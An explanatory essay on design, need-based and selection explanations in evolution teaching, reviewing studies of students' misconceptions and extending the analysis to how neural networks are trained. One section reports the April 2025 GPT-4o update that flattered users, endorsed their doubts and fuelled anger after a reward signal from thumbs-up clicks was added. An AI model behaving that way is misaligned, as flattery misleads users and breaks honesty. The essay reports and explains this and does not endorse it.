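# Design and selection explanations in understanding evolution and neural network training

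## Explaining a trait by its purpose: need, design and selection

A teleological explanation explains why something exists by what it does or is for, as in "we have hearts in order to pump blood". The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728, but such explanations are far older. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, traces them to Plato, who thought a divine craftsman made the universe, and to Aristotle, who thought that animals have some of their features simply because those features are useful to them, with no craftsman involved. Since Darwin, biologists have also been able to use natural selection to explain what a heart is for. Students often confuse these accounts, and a field of research on evolution teaching studies how. People can use the same accounts to explain why an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind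 a chatbot, behaves as it does.

### Three explanations of one brown population

Suppose a population of beetles, some green and some brown, lives in a mostly brown habitat where birds hunt them. Some generations later, every beetle is brown. Why did the population become all brown?

Kampourakis, who gives this example, sets out three possible answers. The first is that an outside agent, such as God or Nature, wanted to preserve the beetles and so caused mutations that turned the green ones brown. The second is that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. The third is that some beetles were brown from the start, and none changed color. Birds ate more of the green ones, and the beetles that escaped became the parents of the next generation.

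Someone who holds any of these views can say that the beetles are brown in order to hide from birds, so all three explanations are teleological. The stories about the outside agent and about need are both forms of design teleology. The first is external, because the intention belongs to an outside agent. The second is internal or, more plainly, need-based, because the intention or need belongs to the organism itself. The story about the birds is selection teleology, in which the trait is there because it gave its past bearers an advantage.

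"They needed to be brown" is a design explanation, even though a student who writes it may have no designer in mind, not even a beetle that chose its own colour. The student treats the need as the cause of the colour, just as an explanation of an aeroplane wing treats the engineer's intention as the cause of the wing's features.

The three explanations assume different causal histories. External design requires an agent who wanted the result and acted to get it, a need-based explanation requires some process by which lacking a thing produces it, and selection requires ancestors that varied, some of which bred more successfully than others. Brown beetles look the same whichever history is true, so nobody can tell the explanations apart by inspecting the beetles or noticing the words "in order to". Kampourakis therefore argues that teachers should correct the assumption of design, not talk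 of purpose as such.

### How natural selection works

Natural selection can be stated briefly, but evidence suggests that it is hard to learn. Gregory (2009) notes in *Understanding Natural Selection* that it is not unusual for surveys to find that fewer than one person in ten has a working understanding of it.

The beetles vary in colour, and colour is inherited, so brown parents tend to have brown young. Birds spot green beetles more easily against a brown background, so brown beetles survive more often and leave more young on average. The next generation therefore contains a larger share of brown beetles, and if the birds and the background stay the same, the share rises again in the generation after that.

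Many offspring die before they breed, which gives this process a lot to act on. Gregory cites oysters, which may release as many as 114 million eggs in one spawning. Oyster numbers stay roughly steady in the long run, so on average only two of a pair's offspring breed. If heritable differences even slightly affect which two, the effect accumulates over the generations. The make-up of the population changes, but no individual beetle or oyster evolves.

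The beetles are a teaching example, but the peppered moth is a close real counterpart. It has a pale speckled form and a dark one. The dark form spread in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, when pollution killed the pale lichen on tree trunks and soot blackened the bark. It declined again after the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, tested directly whether camouflage protects the moths from birds. They first used museum specimens and a model of bird eyesight to show that pale moths match lichen much more closely than dark moths. They then pinned 500 artificial moths, with paper wings and pastry bodies, to lichen-covered trunks in unpolluted woodland where wild birds could eat them. After 48 hours, the estimated chance of survival was 0.64 for the pale moths and 0.43 for the dark ones.

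If the two forms start in equal numbers, applying those survival rates once makes pale moths about 60 per cent of the survivors. If the rates apply once in each of ten generations, and every moth inherits its parents' colour, the pale share passes 98 per cent. No moth in this calculation changes colour or tries to. Real populations are more complicated, and the survival rates come from paper moths over two days, so they don't measure lifetime survival or breeding.

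### Variation does not arise because it is needed

New variants, such as the first brown beetles, come from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA, and from the reshuffling of existing variants in reproduction. Selection changes how common these variants are, but it doesn't create them.

A need-based explanation gets this step wrong. A mutation towards brown is no more likely in a brown habitat, where it would help, than in a green one, where it would expose its bearer to predators. Most mutations make no difference to survival, and among those that do, harmful ones outnumber helpful ones. Biologists call mutations "random" only in the sense that they do not arise because they would be beneficial, as the philosopher Elliott Sober explains in a passage quoted by the biologist Wagner (2012). Which mutations then become common is not random, so it is also a mistake to say that adaptation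 happens by chance.

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943, whose logic Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain in *Historical Highlight*. When a virus attacks a culture of the bacterium *E. coli*, most cells die, but a few are resistant and pass the resistance on. Either contact with the virus makes some cells resistant, or some cells were already resistant and the virus killed the rest. Nobody could watch the mutations happen, so Luria and Delbrück looked for a difference in the numbers of resistant cells that the two explanations predict.

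They grew many small cultures separately and added the virus only at the end. If contact with the virus caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures would have similar counts of resistant cells. If the mutations happened while the cultures were growing, the counts should differ widely, because an early mutant has far more descendants than a late one. In a culture that doubles ten times, a mutation after the eighth doubling leaves 4 resistant cells, while one at the very start can leave up to 1,024.

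The most common number of resistant cells in a culture was zero, but one or a few cultures had hundreds. The variance (a measure of spread) in these counts ranged from about 41 to almost 3,500 among separate cultures, but never rose above 27 among samples from a single large culture. The resistant cells had therefore arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

Luria and Delbrück wisely claimed this only for their own bacterium and virus. Perhaps half of bacteria carry CRISPR-Cas systems, a form of immunity to viruses. Some biologists describe this inherited resistance as partly Lamarckian, meaning that the environment helps to cause the heritable change. The strain in the 1943 experiment happened to lack a working system, and Greenspan and Kukan note that the results would probably have been less clear-cut if it had had one. But even in bacteria with CRISPR-Cas, the resistance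 is produced by a molecular mechanism, not by the cell's need for it.

Future conditions also have no effect on selection. The brown beetles suit the habitat their ancestors lived in, but if the ground turns green next year, selection will not have prepared them for it.

### How developers train a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, loosely inspired by brain cells. Numbers pass from one layer to the next, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input. A large chatbot has billions of parameters, and nobody chooses their values by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, contrasts neural networks, which acquire their abilities from data, with conventional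 programs, which follow instructions that a person wrote.

Training a chatbot begins with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous amount of text through the network. The network is usually trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Suppose the text so far is "the bird ate the green" and the next word is "beetle". The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word to calculate the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on its training examples. The loss is high if the network gave "beetle" a very low probability.

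To correct the model, the training program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, and by how much. It changes all the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. One step makes almost no visible difference. The program repeats it over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant.

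Developers then refine the base model. Part of this work continues the same kind of training on a smaller scale, with examples of good answers in place of general text. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers without needing a correct text to compare them with. In OpenAI's description of this process for ChatGPT, quoted by Willison (2025), developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, a score given to a system's behaviour and used to compute the change in its parameters. The reward may reflect what human judges prefer, or it may come from an automatic check on whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs.

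In everyday English, a reward is something that a child or a dog receives and enjoys. In neural network training, it is a quantity in a calculation that changes the network, and the network may or may not come to want it.

### Why does a chatbot apologise?

A chatbot will very probably apologise if a user tells it that it has made a mistake. One explanation is that programmers wrote a rule to make it apologise. Another is that it wants the user's approval. A third is that parameters producing apologies scored better in training than parameters producing, say, denials, so the training steps moved the network towards apologising. These explanations correspond respectively to the outside agent, the beetles' need and the hungry birds.

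The match is imperfect because, unlike a beetle, a chatbot has makers. Kampourakis accepts external design as a correct explanation only for artifacts, such as aeroplanes, which have wings because engineers wanted them to fly. Chatbot makers also have intentions, and they write some of them down. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Developers also give a finished model standing written instructions, known as a system prompt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to such prompts among its remedies for a model that flattered its users.

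So the answer about programmers is partly right, but it is wrong about how the intention leads to the behaviour. An engineer specifies the shape of a wing, but no one at Anthropic or OpenAI specifies the parameter values that make a model respond to a complaint with an apology. The developers choose the texts, ratings and prompts, and training sets those values, sometimes badly. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

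On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. "It aimed to please the user", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Taken literally, that is an internal design explanation. But the company also gave a causal history, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Nobody had intended to make the model flatter users. This history explains the flattery by what the scoring encouraged, without assuming that the model wanted to please.

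Evidence that flattery scored well in training does not show whether a network wants approval. A beetle's wish to be brown could not have made it brown, but a network might conceivably learn to work out what will win approval and act on that. "It wants approval" would then be a true description of how the network operates.

Whether the explanation by training scores counts as "selection" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection as the standard starting point. They require a population whose members differ and reproduce at different rates, while gradient descent ordinarily adjusts a single network. However, philosophers have found counterexamples to those conditions, and they still disagree about how far the theory of natural selection applies outside living populations.

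## The view that goal-based reasoning blocks understanding of evolution

Students who misunderstand natural selection commonly say that a trait changed because the animals needed it to. Bishop and Anderson (1990), in *Student conceptions of natural selection and its role in evolution*, documented this in 110 American undergraduates taking a biology course outside their major. The students took anonymous, ungraded tests before and after the course. Between 0 and 5 per cent gave the scientific account of how new traits originate and survive, and between 16 and 31 per cent understood the role of variation. Most attributed change to need, ignored differences between individuals, and pictured the trait changing gradually in every member of the population.

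Similar topics were difficult for a much larger group, 1,192 students in another course for non-majors. *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students* lists how a population changes, where variation comes from and how it is inherited among the hardest topics on the students' test.

Appeals to need are only one part of the misunderstanding that Bishop and Anderson describe. A student could believe that every beetle slowly turns brown without believing that the change serves a purpose. Some psychologists and educators nevertheless argue that goal-based reasoning is the main obstacle to understanding selection, and that students will struggle until they learn to control this reasoning.

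### Why goals might get in the way

Small children tend to think that even mountains and rivers exist for a purpose, while teenagers and adults mostly restrict such explanations to living things. Deborah Kelemen, a developmental psychologist who did much of this research, regards explaining things by their purpose as a bias that people never entirely lose. In *Explaining “Why” Matters*, Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen (2026) argue that errors about evolution are predictable results of this bias.

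*The Role of Teleological Thinking in Learning the Darwinian Model of Evolution* (González Galli and Meinardi, 2010) explains how a bias toward goal-based reasoning could block understanding of evolution, rather than merely exist alongside it. It borrows the idea of an "obstacle" from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, meaning a way of thinking that people apply to many subjects and that competes with the scientific model because it does explain things. Goal-based reasoning about animals works well in daily life. Claws do help cats catch prey, and someone who assumes that an unfamiliar organ is useful will usually be right. A student who thinks that bears are white in order to hide in the snow already has an answer, and nothing about the bears prompts the student to ask about ancestors that were not white.

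The rival view is that students just have gaps in their knowledge of evolution, in which case teaching them the missing facts should be enough. If a bias toward goal-based reasoning causes their errors, the errors should return when students meet an unfamiliar case or have to think under pressure, and Elgamal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that they do. Students who rely more on goal-based reasoning should also learn less from a course. Barnes, Evans and colleagues (2017) set out to test this claim in *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students’ ability to learn*.

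### Four different errors

"Goal-based" covers several mistakes that students often run together, and researchers sometimes do too.

One mistake is to treat need as a sufficient cause of evolution. *Are Humans Evolving?*, an account of a classroom discussion, quotes a student who wrote, "When the human population needs to evolve to change to its surroundings, it will." The student doesn't describe any process that would produce the change.

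Another is to credit the organism with a decision or an effort. A student in the same discussion thought humans were evolving protection against new diseases "due more to choice than to natural selection". Both answers are need-based explanations in the broad sense, but only the second requires the organism to have a mind.

A third error is to think that species change because individuals' organs grow with use or shrink with disuse. In *Biological “Misconceptions” are Productive for Students’ Sensemaking*, Svoboda, Bejamin and colleagues describe a college student, Charlie, who could not see why bats would lose their eyes if eyes are useful. He thought about how his own body changed with use and disuse, and proposed that individual bats had moved resources from their eyes to echolocation.

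The last error concerns heredity. In *Many generations later it's just naturally always having fur*, Taber interviewed Bert, a pupil of 15 or 16, who said that dogs trained over and over to retrieve "have puppies that automatically have already got that sense".

Bert's mistake doesn't depend on reasoning about purpose. Someone who expects a dog with a docked tail to have short-tailed puppies makes the same mistake about heredity, even though dogs don't need short tails. Charlie's answer also includes a mechanism, although the mechanism is wrong. The claim that goal-based reasoning blocks understanding therefore fits the answers about need and choice much better than it fits the other two.

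### Why "Lamarckian" is often the wrong label

Researchers have often called all four errors "Lamarckian", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In his *Zoological Philosophy* of 1809, Lamarck proposed that when an animal's surroundings change, its needs change, and new needs lead to new habits. He argued that organs grow stronger or larger with more use and shrink with disuse, and that the young inherit these changes. Giraffes, he wrote, acquired long necks and forelegs from reaching for high leaves, a "habit long maintained in all its race" (translation quoted in Memorial University's *Giraffe streching*). Lamarck also believed in a "power of life", which Stanford's *Diving into the mind of pioneering French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck* compares with forces such as gravity and magnetism.

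In Lamarck's theory, need changes an animal only through its habits. His explanation of the giraffe depends on the animal exercising its neck. A beetle can't exercise its colour, so the explanation "they turned brown because they needed to hide" can't include this step.

Kampourakis and Zogza, whom González Galli and Meinardi cite, compared Lamarck's ideas with those of 15-year-olds. They gave the students five written problems, including one about giraffes' necks and one about green and brown beetles. Most students thought needs directly cause changes in animals' bodies. They also accepted that species can die out, whereas Lamarck thought species are transformed and do not go extinct.

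Translation may have added to the confusion. Memorial University's *How the Giraffe Got Its Neck* points out that Lamarck's word *besoin* can mean either "want" or "need". Translating it as "want" implies that the giraffe has a goal, which it may not have if it merely needs a longer neck. Lamarck was not alone in believing that acquired traits could be inherited, since Darwin also believed that the effects of use and disuse could pass to offspring.

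How common Lamarckian answers are depends on the definition. In *The Interpretation of Students' Lamarckian Explanations*, Boersma and Geraedts count an answer as Lamarckian only if individual organisms adapt to their environment during their lives and then pass the changes on. By that standard, they had found hardly any Lamarckian answers in their own small classroom study. When critics objected that other researchers had found plenty, they reviewed twelve studies, including their own. Five reported only percentages for a whole group, which can't show whether individual students were consistent. One that did follow individuals found that 28 of 35 primary-school children gave consistent explanations, but only three of the 28 were consistently Lamarckian. Boersma and Geraedts conclude that students probably construct Lamarckian answers on the spot. They were defending their own result, and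 they call the evidence on consistency inconclusive, but their strict definition is a good one.

The label matters for teaching because a lesson showing that children don't inherit the muscles their parents built would correct Bert's mistake but wouldn't help a student who thinks that need changes the species directly.

### The evolutionary medicine course

Barnes and colleagues wanted to know whether students' attitudes to evolution or their ways of reasoning had more effect on learning. They studied two successive years of a semester-long course on evolutionary medicine, which uses evolution to explain why bodies are vulnerable to disease, at a selective American public university. The same two instructors taught it both times, with lectures, discussions, laboratory exercises and a term paper on the evolutionary background of a disease. On the first day, 190 students took a test. Their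 average age was 19.5, and 62 per cent were aiming for careers in medicine or public health. On the last day, 144 took the second test, and 129 gave complete answers both times.

The researchers measured understanding with the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection, a 20-question multiple-choice test whose wrong answers are based on misconceptions that students are known to hold. Its examples did not come from the course. To measure acceptance, the researchers asked whether evolutionary principles explain the origins of reptiles, humans and viruses. They also asked about religion, parents' education and attitudes to evolution, and how much the students had already learned about the subject.

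The scale for goal-based reasoning had only three statements, which students rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

- Natural selection shapes health and longevity.
- Evolutionary changes arise in response to the needs of organisms to adapt to their environment.
- Natural selection shapes healthy inclinations.

Over the semester, the average score on the inventory rose from 14.1 to 16.4, and average agreement with the three statements fell from 3.8 to 2.4. Barnes and colleagues then ran three multiple regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the other measured factors are held constant. The table gives the standardised coefficients, which put all the factors on a common scale. A negative coefficient means a higher score on the factor went with a lower outcome.

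| Factor | Acceptance at the start | Understanding at the start | Understanding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based reasoning | 0.04 | −0.30* | −0.24* (measured at the end) |
| Acceptance of evolution | – | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Parents' attitude to evolution | 0.52* | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Student's religiosity | −0.27* | −0.18* | −0.09 |
| Earlier learning about evolution | 0.12* | 0.27* | 0.00 |
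| Understanding at the start | −0.04 | – | 0.58* |

*Statistically significant. Parents' education, also in each regression, was never significant.*

Parents and religion predicted whether students accepted evolution, but neither these factors nor acceptance itself predicted how much students learned about natural selection. After the regression controlled for first-day scores, only goal-based reasoning predicted learning. Each extra point of agreement with goal-based reasoning on the five-point scale went with about 0.8 fewer correct answers out of 20. The lack of a link between acceptance and learning is encouraging for teachers, because it suggests that students who doubt evolution can still learn how selection works. However, few students in this group doubted it much, as average acceptance on the first day was 4.1 out of 5.

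### Did goal-based reasoning hold the students back?

The regression can't establish that goal-based reasoning affects students' ability to learn, although the study's title uses the word "impact". The measure of goal-based reasoning in the last column is students' agreement on the final day, which they reported in the same session as the inventory. A student who has spent a semester learning that variation doesn't arise to meet needs should disagree with a statement that it does, so low agreement may be a result of learning or just another measure of it.

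A fairer test would be whether students who began the course with more goal-based reasoning learned less. Barnes and colleagues don't report that regression. Their list of first-day measures that correlated with final understanding, which may be incomplete, includes acceptance of evolution but not goal-based reasoning. The correlation with acceptance was weak and disappeared when the other factors were held constant. Even so, the comparison in the title is uneven, because reasoning was measured on the last day and acceptance on the first.

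Another difficulty is that only one of the three statements, the one about needs, expresses a need-based explanation. The statement about health and longevity is misleading because selection favours whatever increases reproduction, even if it harms health. But a student could agree with it on the sound Darwinian grounds that healthy animals often leave more young. The course was also about disease and its evolutionary causes, so disagreement may partly reflect what a student learned in it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is narrow and that the field needs validated measures.

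Agreeing with a sentence is also different from using it to explain something. González Galli and Meinardi suggest asking students what "polar bears turned white during their evolution in order to camouflage in the snow" would mean coming from a Darwinian biologist, and then from a relative who knows little biology. As with the brown beetles, the wording fits more than one explanation. The biologist would be using it as shorthand for a history of selection, and a student who writes "they needed to be white" may be doing the same.

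Young children's goal-based answers tend to come with wrong mechanisms, and so do some college students', so some students certainly aren't just abbreviating a correct explanation. Svoboda and colleagues describe another student, Layla, who knew that variation comes from random mutations but could not see how randomness would fit a group of Indonesian swimmers so well to their environment. She proposed instead that the swimmers had developed stronger lungs through use and passed them on. Her explanation closely matches Lamarck's and is a real alternative to selection.

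Svoboda and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Kelemen's. They interviewed 13 students, six of whom used "Lamarckian" ideas, and argue that such ideas help students reason instead of blocking them. A paper from the same project, *Reinterpreting Lamarckianism as Generative Mechanistic Reasoning about Natural Selection*, explains that these ideas appeared when students noticed that they needed a mechanism and tried to construct one. Charlie later combined his idea about individual bats with a population-level explanation, which shows that a wrong mechanism can be a step towards a better one. However, six students are too few to show that such ideas never get in the way.

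### Newer evidence

Students' explanations of evolution vary with the question, which would be unexpected if goal-based reasoning were a fixed obstacle. *Students explain evolution by natural selection differently for humans versus nonhuman animals* reports that whether a question concerned humans or cheetahs significantly predicted what students wrote. Czinczel and Furtak (2025) examined answers about animals gaining traits and plants losing them, and found that a single total score misses crucial elements of students' ideas. These results favour the view that students assemble explanations as they answer, though one could reasonably argue that students do have a goal-based bias and some questions trigger it more than others.

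Experiments are better at showing what causes what. *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution* summarises a large experiment that Hartelt and Martens ran in 2024. Students who examined their own intuitions and learned where intuitive thinking does and doesn't apply explained evolution better than students who were taught only the content. Some undergraduate courses now challenge goal-based reasoning directly.

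Elgamal and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of explaining the bias. They randomly assigned 127 American elementary-school teachers to three versions of an online course. All watched an animated story in which an animal population evolves by natural selection. One group then heard only general advice about teaching the topic accurately. A second group also saw examples of students' purpose-based errors, with corrections. A third group saw the same examples and corrections, plus about seven minutes on why people find purpose-based explanations natural.

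On 15 questions from the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection, chosen to test whether the learning carried over to unfamiliar cases, the averages rose as follows:

| Version of the course | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Errors corrected | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Errors corrected and the bias explained | 7.9 | 10.7 |

After adjustment for starting scores, the teachers who learned about the bias scored 1.7 questions higher than the general-advice group, a statistically significant difference. They scored 0.9 higher than the group that saw only corrections, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore supports combining corrections with an explanation of the bias, but it does not show that the explanation adds anything to the corrections. The combination took about 14 minutes longer than the general advice, and nobody retested the teachers weeks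 later.

A second test used a new animal in a situation similar to the story's. Before the course, 59 per cent of the teachers expressed a misconception, and afterwards 24 per cent did, with no significant difference between the groups. Elgamal and colleagues suggest that the story alone may have been enough for this easier test. If so, many teachers dropped their misconceptions after seeing how selection works, whether or not anyone had warned them about goal-based reasoning.

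## The view that assumed design, not purpose, is the error

Kampourakis used to call students' errors about evolution "teleological", as many researchers do. He later decided the label was misleading, because "we have hearts in order to pump blood" can be a correct explanation. In his view, the error is assuming that the heart was designed. Whether teachers should use such wording in class is a separate question, since a student may hear design in it even when the teacher means selection.

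### How pumping blood can explain a heart

If we say that we have a heart in order to pump blood, we seem to explain the heart by something that happens only after it exists. Two other answers to "Why do we have a heart?" avoid this puzzle because they describe earlier events. One is that cells in that part of the developing body turned into heart muscle. The other is that hearts gave our ancestors an advantage and so became universal.

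According to Kampourakis, the answer about pumping is correct if it rests on the answer about ancestors. A baby has a heart partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and have children with the same kind of heart. The pumping that the baby's own heart will do in future is not part of the explanation.

Drawing on work by the philosopher James Lennox, he sets out the reasoning in steps for the brown beetles:

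1. The beetles in this population are brown.
2. Brown colour conceals a beetle in a brown habitat.
3. Concealed beetles avoid predators, which is an advantage.
4. Selection would therefore favour brown beetles.
5. Therefore, concealment is the cause of the brown colour's presence.

The conclusion also requires that selection actually did what step 4 says it would do. In a small population, a flood might have killed the last green beetles, and the surviving brown beetles would be just as well hidden. Kampourakis accepts this condition, arguing that a trait exists in order to do something only if selection favoured it for doing that. The same condition separates purposes from side effects. A heart produces a pulse as reliably as it moves blood, but the pulse did not help our ancestors have more children.

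### From structure to purpose, and from purpose to cause

A student who explains why hearts exist makes two inferences, usually without noticing. The student first infers a purpose from structure, reasoning that hearts pump blood and so exist in order to pump blood. The student then infers a cause from that purpose, such as that God designed hearts for pumping, that bodies need them, or that selection favoured them. Kampourakis accepts the first inference and faults the second only when the cause is a designer or a need. A teacher who follows him would agree that the heart is for pumping, and then ask how it came to be there.

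His terms are less consistent than his argument. In his title, he blames the design stance, the intuitive habit of treating the parts of a thing as if they had been made for a purpose. Yet in one passage he calls the inference from structure to purpose an inference to "design" and says it is fine. The paper's summary table is clearer, because there he accepts only that a structure exists in order to perform its function.

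Children start explaining the features of living things by their purpose at an early age. Kampourakis describes an experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, who offered seven- and eight-year-olds two explanations of why plants and emeralds are green: being green helps there be more of them, or they are made of tiny green parts. Most children chose the first explanation for plants and the second for emeralds. They were more discriminating than small children who think mountains have a purpose, but they grouped plants with things like watches, whose parts have functions. Other studies suggest that people see purpose in nature whatever their religious background, so a student can reason this way without being a creationist.

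### Aeroplanes and birds

Every aeroplane has wings that suit flying because engineers wanted it to fly. A small Cessna has shorter wings than an Airbus, and no engineer would swap them, because the Airbus could not take off with the Cessna's wings and the Cessna could not lift the weight of the Airbus's.

Eagles fly with their wings and penguins swim with theirs, while ostriches do neither. If someone had designed wings for flying, it would be odd to find them on an ostrich. It makes sense if birds inherited wings from common ancestors and selection then favoured different uses in different lineages. So Kampourakis accepts "eagles have wings in order to fly" as shorthand for a history in which flying gave the eagle's ancestors an advantage.

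He rejects need-based explanations for aeroplanes as well as birds. An aeroplane without wings needs them, but it gets them only if an engineer notices the need and acts on it, and birds have no such engineer.

### Why dolphins have no gills

Kampourakis proposes a classroom exercise to help students see the difference. Students explain four facts about dolphins and sharks twice, once by the principle that organisms have the features they need to survive and once by selection and ancestry.

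| Question | Organisms have what they need | Selection and ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Why are dolphins streamlined? | To swim fast, as they need to | Swimming fast was an advantage, so selection favoured the shape |
| Why are sharks streamlined? | To swim fast, as they need to | Swimming fast was an advantage, so selection favoured the shape |
| Why do sharks have gills? | To breathe underwater, as they need to | Breathing underwater was an advantage, so selection favoured gills |
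| Why do dolphins have no gills? | They have lungs, to get more oxygen from the air, as they need to | Their ancestors on land had evolved lungs, and gills had not lasted in their lineage |

Streamlining gives students no reason to prefer either column, but gills give them a reason to prefer the answers from selection and ancestry. If sharks have gills to meet the needs of life underwater, dolphins should have them too. They don't, so the need-based answers conflict. The answers from selection and ancestry are consistent, since sharks descend from animals that kept their gills and dolphins descend from land mammals that had none.

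Kampourakis calls the need-based answers logically incompatible, which is a little too strong. A student could defend them by saying that dolphins use more oxygen than sharks and therefore need air. But the student would be inferring the need from the trait, and anyone can infer a need that way for any trait.

A story he remembers from a documentary makes the stubborn reply harder to defend. Two orcas separated a grey whale from her newborn calf, then pushed the calf under again and again until it drowned. The calf could hardly have had a greater need for gills, which would have saved it, but whales still have none.

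The exercise works less well against belief in an external designer, who might give gills to one swimmer and lungs to another for reasons of its own. Kampourakis treats explicit creationism as a separate problem. Unlike the other answers in its column, the one about the dolphin's missing gills cites no advantage. Students who work through it learn that some of an animal's traits are simply inherited.

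### Cummins's objection

The philosopher Robert Cummins denies that a trait's function ever explains its presence. In *Neo-teleology* (2002), he argues that supposing otherwise trivialises natural selection. One of his reasons, which Kampourakis quotes without answering directly, is that the traits competing in a population typically have the same function. If some animals have strong hearts and others weak ones, and the strong hearts spread, pumping blood can't explain why, because the weak hearts pumped blood too.

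Complex organs such as hearts evolved through many small changes to earlier structures, not through competition between animals with the organ and animals without it. In a passage that Birch (2009) quotes in *Teleological Explanation*, Cummins points out that nobody believes wings spread from a winged songbird born into a wingless population. The beetle example hides this difficulty because green beetles on brown ground are not concealed. A contest between two shades of brown would be more typical, and both would conceal the beetle to some degree.

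A more modest reply is that selection of strong hearts over weak ones explains why our hearts pump well, even if it doesn't explain why we have hearts. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, makes a related point against an earlier version of Cummins's argument. What a heart does strongly influences which mutations last, though not which ones occur. He compares this to a stone with a hollow that people use to hold holy water. A glacier made the hollow, so its use can't explain its shape, but it does explain why the stone has a place in their rituals.

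Birch thinks the modest reply claims too little, and tries to defend the claim about hearts themselves. He uses the biologist Sewall Wright's picture of a landscape in which each point is a possible genetic make-up, and the height of the ground is how successfully an organism with that make-up survives and breeds. Individuals slightly higher up leave more offspring, so over many generations the population tends to climb. If the slopes are fairly smooth and don't shift much, populations that start in many different places will arrive at the same peak. Beating hearts are at a peak because they circulate the blood. "Hearts beat in order to circulate the blood" is then a reasonable summary of the climb, and it doesn't require that beating hearts ever competed with non-beating ones.

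This seems a good answer to Cummins for hearts, eyes and wings, the examples teachers like to use, but it depends on the shape of the landscape. A population can get stuck on a low peak, with lower ground between it and a higher one. Dolphins may be stuck in this way, because working gills might serve them well but the first small step from lungs towards gills might not.

A newer objection concerns traits whose success depends on how common they are. Christie, Brusse and colleagues use the example of the Gouldian finch of northern Australia in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones out of nesting holes, but they have less time and energy left for their young. The more red-heads there are, the more they fight each other, and wild populations settle at about three black-headed birds to one red-headed.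 Saying that red-heads are aggressive in order to win nesting holes identifies a real advantage, but it can't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised in 2026) reports two replies. Samir Okasha suggests that the problem is less severe if such populations usually reach a stable balance. Justin Garson argues that it is often right to cite a trait's partial contribution even when the full explanation is more complicated. Garson's reply seems enough for a school lesson, where someone who asks why these beetles are brown is rarely asking why that exact number of them are.

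### Traits that selection did not favour for their present use

Noses hold up glasses, but nobody thinks selection favoured noses for doing so. Feathers are a less obvious case. They may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped with flight. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that takes on a use selection did not originally favour it for. If feathers have this history, "birds have feathers in order to fly" may explain why flying birds still have them, but not why feathers first spread.

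The inference from structure to purpose can also go wrong, although Kampourakis presents it to teachers as the safe one. He knows that some traits perform functions they were not selected for, but he suggests that assuming functions come from selection might be useful in teaching, because students will otherwise attribute them to design. He denies that this commits him to the view that selection explains everything, and mentions drift, the chance changes in how common a variant is.

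This simplification is risky. A student who answers "selection favoured it" to every question has replaced one automatic answer with another, and still doesn't ask what happened. Kampourakis's own exercise offers some protection, because that answer is wrong for the dolphin's missing gills.

### Can students learn the distinction?

Kampourakis had no classroom data and says twice that his proposal needs empirical research. Earlier lessons had mostly taught students to reject purpose altogether. In a 1990 study by D. R. Richardson, students who had heard a lecture on the subject chose purpose-based explanations of bodily functions 12 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without instruction. The drop is not clearly a success, because many of the rejected explanations were arguably correct, a problem Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver raise in *Using dialogic interventions to decrease children’s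 use of inappropriate teleological explanations*.

Their own experiment comes much closer to testing the distinction. They randomly assigned half of 24 English schoolchildren, aged nine and a half on average, to two 15-minute discussions, one about elephants' trunks and one about rabbits' ears. In each, a small group looked at a cartoon with four competing explanations and argued about which were good. The other twelve had no lessons on the subject.

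The explanations came in matched pairs. In one version, some camels thought that humps would be good for storing fat and started to grow them. In the other, camels had always varied in the size of their humps. In both versions, the better-equipped camels survived to have more babies, and both ended with a statement of what humps are for. The children therefore couldn't tell the versions apart by rejecting every mention of purpose, and had to attend to where the trait came from.

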